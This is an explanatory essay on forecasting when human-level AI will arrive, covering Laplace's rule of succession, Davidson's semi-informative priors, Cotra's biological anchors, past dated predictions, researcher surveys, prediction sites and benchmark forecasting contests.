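A forecaster can extend a trend to a date only if somebody has measured the technology's progress and she knows what level it has to reach. People disagree about both the measure and the level for human-level AI, and some technologies give her nothing to measure until somebody builds the first one. She still knows how long people have been trying without success. If she adds an assumption about how hard the problem looked at the start, she can calculate the probability that they will succeed by any given date.

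### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His method applies equally to a run of failures. We treat each year of effort as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, *p*, and start by assuming that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

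If we knew *p*, the chance of failing *n* years in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since we don't, we average over all its possible values:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of failing *n* + 1 years in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1), the chance of failing *n* years in a row, gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that another failure follows the first *n*. The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

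AI research began as a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing human-level AI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of success by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

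But the rule also gives even odds of success in the first year, when *n* is zero. Anyone who had used it at Dartmouth would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. It rises to 99% if each trial is a month and falls to 83% if each trial is two years.

The 20% forecast is too high for the same reason. Laplace's rule uses only an effort's failures so far as evidence that it won't succeed next year, but we also know that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. Similarly, the rule gives a month-old building roughly even odds of coming down within another month, because it leaves out how long buildings usually stand.

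### Davidson's four inputs

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson adapted the rule to include that kind of knowledge. He was forecasting when programs would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one update a year, covering only the effort going into AI and whether anybody had succeeded.

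Laplace's rule gives the same answers as counting past successes and failures after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. To make the rule less optimistic, a forecaster can add more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and *X* − 1 imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/*X*. After *n* real failures, it is 1/(*X* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *m* years and cancelling as before gives

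chance of success within *m* years = 1 − (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson preferred an *X* of about 300, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

His full method has four inputs:

- **First-trial probability.** This is the 1/*X* in the formula, and it affects the answer most. An *X* of 100 gives 8.9% by 2036, and an *X* of 1,000 gives 1.5%.
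- **Virtual successes.** These are the imaginary successes, and a forecaster who adds fewer of them lowers her estimate faster after each failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought values between a half and one reasonable. Using a half lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.
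- **Start date.** Failures before this date don't count. Starting in 2000, when $1 billion could first buy roughly the computing power of a human brain, gives 4.8%. Someone could also argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. But little technical progress happened in a typical ancient year, and when Davidson gave such years less weight, all those before 1956 counted as only 140 to 220 modern ones. The forecast was then about 3%.
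- **Definition of a trial.** A trial can be a year, or a given increase in research or computation.

The unit of time no longer matters, as long as the forecaster converts *X* to the same unit. An *X* of 300 years gives a 25% chance of success in the first century. If each trial is a month, an *X* of 3,600 gives the same 25%, and the forecast for 2036 is still 4.2%.

The long record of failure lowers these forecasts only modestly. With an *X* of 300, 64 failed years reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, or by about 18%. The failures alone can't justify putting the chance by 2036 below 1%. Someone who holds that view must also believe that the problem looked extremely hard in 1956, or have evidence that the formula leaves out.

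### The same forecast at the end of 2026

If nobody has built human-level AI by the end of 2026, *n* will be 70 and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. The formula then gives 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%, compared with 4.2% six years earlier.

Almost all of the fall comes from having less time left. The yearly chance has dropped only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of success within the next sixteen years is still about 4.2%. But under this rule, any forecast for a fixed date falls each year, even while AI improves quickly. The rule counts a year in which researchers solve half of the remaining problems as one failure, the same as a year in which they solve none.

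Counting from Bhabha's prediction in 1955, fusion researchers will have gone 71 years without a commercial power plant by the end of 2026. With the same *X* of 300, the chance of having one by the end of 2036 is also 2.6%. The problem is that the formula gives the two technologies the same odds because their efforts are almost equally old, regardless of how fast either is advancing.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about progress because he wanted a starting point that a forecaster could adjust. Suppose she thinks the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Her probability then rises from 2.6% to about 21%. The factor of ten comes from the inside view, and in this example it matters far more than the exact choice of *X*.

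### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. The last column of the table applies the formula to each value, assuming a start in 1956 and no success by 2020.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Such fields often succeed; 11 examples took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic), and at least 1/3,000 | 4.2% or 12%, and at least 0.5% |
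| Important technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | High odds for each would imply too many arriving at once | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, perhaps below 4.2% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two have ever happened | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

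The conservative 1/300 comes from the first class, which Davidson considered the most relevant. He judged that a field like AI should have about a 25% chance of reaching a central goal within a century. Setting 100/(*X* + 99) equal to 0.25 gives *X* = 301.

The second class is a check on optimism. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a 1% chance of being achieved each year, about one should arrive every decade, but Davidson expected fewer than one every two decades. The conjectures have the best data, which comes from a count by AI Impacts, but he thought they resembled AI least.

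He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and said that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for the first-trial probability was 1/1,000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's explainer mistakenly gives his best guess for this probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have raised that chance to about 15%.

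### Counting researchers or computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because a field with a thousand researchers should get further in a year than a field with ten. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much work the problem would take. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of work then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

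Total US research effort had grown by about 4.3% a year since 1930, and Davidson took that as the typical pace behind his 1/300. He estimated from publication counts that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as usual. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 typical years and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth gives past failures more weight, but it raises the chance of future success by more.

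In Davidson's third definition, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. To compare computation with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

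He also needed to guess future spending. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost about $4.6 million in computation. Davidson assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036. He estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 7% if the largest training run that year cost $100 million, and about 13% if it cost $100 billion.

Other ways of setting the odds per unit of computation gave higher answers. One assumed a 50% chance of success by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, which Davidson put at 10²⁴ operations. Another assumed a 50% chance by the time a run matched all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, and ignored failures from before computers were powerful enough. His average across these methods and the two levels of spending was 15%.

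### How he reached 8%

Davidson combined the three definitions with some chance that human-level AI is impossible. He gave each possibility a weight, then adjusted the weights according to how likely each made failure up to 2020. Failure was certain if human-level AI is impossible, but had an 82% chance under the calendar-year version with an *X* of 300, so that version lost a little weight.

This adjustment sharply lowers forecasts that start from optimistic assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that human-level AI is impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule gave 64 straight failures only a 1 in 65 chance, so by 2020 she should be about 94% sure that it is impossible, and her forecast for 2036 falls to about 1%. If she had used an *X* of 100 instead, her forecast would be 6.3%.

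| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, in calendar years | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
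| **Chance by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson got the low and high estimates by choosing several pessimistic or several optimistic inputs at once. He considered both quite extreme, but he set the weights by intuition. He also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody succeeded by the end of 2025.

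### What developers have spent since

Davidson's lower figures for 2036 went out of date within a few years, although companies rarely publish the cost of a training run. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computation to train Google's Gemini Ultra, announced the same year, cost about $191 million. In 2024 Dario Amodei said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, which was Davidson's central assumption for 2036. A single run costing $100 billion is still far off. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars each year, but that money pays for many data centres, which they will use for years.

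Higher spending doesn't necessarily raise the forecast, because it also means that more trials have already failed. In a typical field, total research doubles about every 16.5 years. If one of those doublings is equivalent to five doublings of computation, each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 years of research in a typical field. Davidson's central assumption about cost and spending implied about 14 doublings of computation between 2020 and 2036. If the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated continued through 2026, about 12 of them have already happened.

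The chance of success by 2036 now depends on how much further the largest training runs grow. With an *X* of 300 and Davidson's exchange rate between research and computation, the forecast from the end of 2026 is:

- about 1.5% if training runs stop growing at the size he had assumed for 2036;
- about 6% if they double every year;
- about 11% if they keep quadrupling every year.

The last case would require a million times as much computation within ten years, far more than the likely supply of electricity and chips could support. The middle case is more plausible, and its result is slightly below the 7% that Davidson got in 2020 from his most cautious assumption about spending. His forecast of growth was much too low, but correcting it doesn't raise the answer much, because AI developers have already used so much of the extra computation without reaching human-level AI.

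### Objections to the method

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called the method "useless", arguing that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial". The research in 1956 was not a complete attempt at human-level AI that failed, and each later year built on the work before it. The commenter therefore thought it made no sense to give a first trial a probability, let alone to base later forecasts on it.

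Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic but replies that a forecaster can skip them and directly choose a probability distribution for the total waiting time. The first-trial probability then describes how much of that distribution falls early, and she can set it by asking how likely success was within 50 or 100 years.

Davidson also tried models in which AI needs several separate advances, sometimes in a fixed order. The yearly chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. Requiring two advances raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The forecast rose because success became less likely in the early years, so more of the 25% fell in later ones.

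This is a good answer to the complaint about trials, but it assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many advances are still missing. Suppose she knows that three independent advances remain and people have worked on all of them since 1956. Even under Laplace's optimistic rule, each has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and the chance of all three arriving by then is 0.8%. People who expect a long wait often believe they can name several missing advances, so the disagreement with them is about AI itself, and no choice of *X* can settle it.

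The other main objection is survivorship bias, because Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies omits projects that failed. A median of 75 years among the successes would suggest an *X* of about 76, and a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036. He acknowledges the bias and says he tried to correct for it by using the more conservative 1/300. If all 11 had taken less than a century, his 25% would amount to assuming three failures for every success.

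That correction may be about right, but Davidson did not count the failures. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. He replies that alchemy would need different inputs, because people tried it for many centuries, few work on it now, and it was more likely to be impossible from the start. Human brains, by contrast, show that general intelligence is possible.

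These answers justify treating AI differently from alchemy, but they don't show how often serious scientific fields reach their goals. To find out, Davidson proposed collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have predicted them. His report doesn't include that test.

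## How dated predictions of human-level AI have fared

Davidson spread the probability in his forecast over many decades, but other forecasters have named a date. They began doing so in the 1950s, so some of their dates have passed. A fair score has to use each forecaster's original wording and date.

### Early predictions, from chess to any human job

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces its four predictions. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. They also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about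 such programs.

None of these predictions had clearly come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for about sixty years. Critics can still disagree about whether the music prediction has come true, and the psychology prediction is too loosely worded to score.

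Much of the delay in chess was the time computers took to become fast enough. A leading IBM computer of the mid-1950s could do about 12,000 additions a second. Deep Blue, even without its special chess chips, could do roughly 11 billion calculations a second, about a million times as many. That increase takes 20 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling every two years. To win by 1967 with the same method, computers would have had to double in speed every six months.

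In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. His view is defensible if the question is whether computers would ever do these things. But every prediction included the phrase "within ten years", and anyone who planned around that date would have been badly misled.

The lecture also contained a much bigger claim, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Nobody can score that prediction because it has no date. Simon set a date in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of that work.

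Alan Turing had been more cautious. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2024, and GPT-4 convinced people that it was human in 54% of conversations. Turing's prediction came true, but probably about twenty years late. He was much closer on hardware, expecting computers to have a memory of about a billion bits by 2000, which is roughly what an ordinary home computer had that year.

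### Dates taken from hardware trends

Later forecasters tried to calculate a date rather than rely on enthusiasm. They estimated how much computing the brain does, then extended the trend in computer speed to find when computers would reach that level.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its equivalent at 10¹⁴ instructions a second and expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. They did, as a graphics card that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for $1,599 does roughly that many arithmetic operations a second. But Moravec also expected useful general-purpose robots by about 2010, and those have still not arrived. He expected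 robots with human intelligence around 2040.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2019, and that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029. In 2019 a graphics card costing about $1,000 fell short by a factor of at least a hundred. The 2029 prediction is still open, and Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

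Nick Bostrom's 1997 paper *How long before superintelligence?* argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. He estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If Moore's law continued, the best computers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. They did so in about 2005 and 2016. By then, he thought, neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough for programmers to copy how it learns. In a later postscript he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance. His deadline is seven years away and now looks less far-fetched, because of AI systems that owe little to detailed copying of the brain.

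The hardware forecasts were therefore mostly good, but the predicted speed was not enough to produce human-level AI. One reason is that these calculations covered the computation needed to run a brain-like program and left out the computation needed to create it. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. A computer of the speed Moravec had in mind would have needed about 32 years to do that, and GPT-3 was far below human level at most work.

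### The claim that AI is always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in a larger set of predictions, collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were no different from non-experts' dates.

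The last finding was a mistake. When Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts examined the data a few years later, they found no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction. AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that people who worked on human-level AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

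We can't tell from that difference which group knows more. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, and working on it may also make them hopeful. The collection also probably leans toward early dates, because someone who thinks a machine is thirty years away is more likely to publish a date than someone who thinks it is two hundred years away. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists instead of collecting volunteered predictions, and their median answer was about 50 years. So "AI is always twenty years away" describes the people who made public predictions better than the whole field.

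### Driverless cars

Driving is only one job, but forecasts about it are easier to check. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service by 2021 using cars without steering wheels. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

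Ford and Tesla missed their dates, despite heavy spending across the industry. By 2022 companies had spent about $100 billion on driverless vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that year. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

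But driverless cars did arrive. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The cars stay within areas that Waymo has prepared, and remote staff give advice when the software can't work out a situation.

How late driverless cars were depends on the goal. Brin predicted that ordinary people would experience one within five years, and it took eight, an overrun of 60%, close to the honours students' 64%. Nobody has yet built a car that anyone can buy and that will drive itself anywhere. Google's prototypes had driven 140,000 miles on public roads by 2010, with only occasional human help, but engineers then spent ten years on the rare situations in which the cars could still fail. The impressive prototype was therefore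 a poor guide to when a service would launch. A forecaster should expect similar delays for any AI that has to work reliably without supervision, and shorter ones where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, improved on the older hardware forecasts by asking how much computation training a human-level system would take. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

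Cotra estimated how much computation transformative AI would need and when developers would have it. For the first estimate, she weighted and combined several biological comparisons, or anchors. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the system must learn to complete. Another used all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. For the second estimate, she projected how fast developers' budgets would grow, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much training methods would improve. The product of these is called effective compute. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely once the effective compute available exceeds the amount needed, and her median date for that was in the early 2050s.

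Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and nearly right about budgets and prices. Her big error was expecting training methods to improve by only about 30% a year. They improved by about 200% a year, according to Epoch AI figures that John Crox used in a 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold.

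Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. By a simplified calculation, that takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the estimate for training methods would cut the 22 years to about 13. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the later model, which Davidson published in 2023, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

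Cotra took her figure from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, then assumed slower progress on harder problems. Later researchers found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where more is left to discover. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. In an early review, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, pointed out that she had entered quantities like this one as single values instead of ranges, which made the final forecast look too certain. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecasts.

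But Alexander is comparing an old forecast with newer ones. Cotra was measurably wrong about how fast effective compute would grow. Nobody yet knows whether she was wrong about the date, because transformative AI doesn't exist and the amount of computation it would need is still just as uncertain.

Some critics object to the anchors themselves. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* points out that nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, and argues that a method that gives weight to such a number is detached from reality. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the result hardly changes if you keep only the most plausible one. This defends the result, but it also means the other anchors added little information.

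Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific fault, found by a reader named David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra judged the AI methods of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provided little evidence about the AI methods of 2020.

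Others suspect that Cotra settled on a date in the 2050s because it sounded respectable. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that if she had used a better figure for training methods, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander answered that she had used the only suitable study available. The reader noted that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply a higher figure for training methods. So she could have reached an earlier date in 2020, but that isn't evidence that social pressure stopped her.

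### What surveys of researchers say

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in 2022, to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

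AI Impacts published the 2042 figure in September 2026 but collected the answers behind it in December 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

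AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similar gap for 2023, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

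AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Respondents may picture a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation", and something more abstract when they read "task". Grace (2025) defends the survey's methods in *FAQ* but confirms that seemingly unimportant differences in wording change the answers, so she keeps asking the same thing in several ways. One honest way to report the results is to pool the two questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, does this and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting only the 2042 figure leaves out the question that gives the later date.

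### Panels and prediction sites

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts a stricter question, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To qualify, an AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be on sale, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists.

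The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. If an expert gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and puts half of that probability by 2050, she gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065.

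The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a form of Turing's test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. The definition of a "general AI system" adds harder tests, including one in which a robot assembles a model car.

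The forecast date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even though AI systems improved greatly. One possible reason is that developers have little to gain by putting one system through this particular set of tests, which includes a conversation test from a contest last held in 2019. If so, the date now depends partly on when somebody runs the tests, which is a risk for any forecast that defines its target by a list of tests.

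### Newer forecasts, and what they are forecasting

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates were slightly earlier still by August.

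In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now thought it likely that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed the work down much. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without it. They changed their minds after METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

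Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real work inside companies than these forecasts imply. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given the same milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A date that can move by a year or more in three months reflects current opinion and isn't a reliable deadline for planning.

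Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said artificial general intelligence already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The definition was a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows how much earlier the date can be under a looser definition.

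In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but he thinks it could easily take another ten years before AI actually does half of them. The later date is more useful for forecasting unemployment, and the earlier one for forecasting when AI could design a weapon.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or most likely date |
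|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
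| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI on sale outperforms most professionals in every desk job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |

Different people made these forecasts, so the definitions can't account for the whole 71-year spread. The two AI Impacts rows show the effect of wording most clearly, because AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions within one group of researchers. The difference in wording alone moved the date by 56 years.

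Forecasts can also differ greatly depending on who is asked. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic employees whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. 39% of the public and 91% of the employees expected it. The employees see new models before anyone else, but they also chose to work at an AI company and would profit from its success. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better information.

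## How forecasts of measured AI progress have fared

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but forecasts of benchmark results can be checked within a few years. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, so scorers have much less to argue about than they did with Kurzweil's predictions. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a system is useful for anything else.

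### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

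One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. AI also improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly at classifying images that someone had altered to fool it.

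The MATH result came from Minerva, a system Google announced on the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. One benchmark on one date is therefore a noisy test of a forecaster, especially when a single paper can raise the score sevenfold.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026, then four years away.

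Forecasters who had seen these results did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no chance to the MMLU score that GPT-4 reached. Steinhardt had listed specific improvements he thought researchers might make, and they made most of them, although he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data. His forecasts were a modest success for the inside view, based on two questions.

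### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY, in the table, tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

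| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

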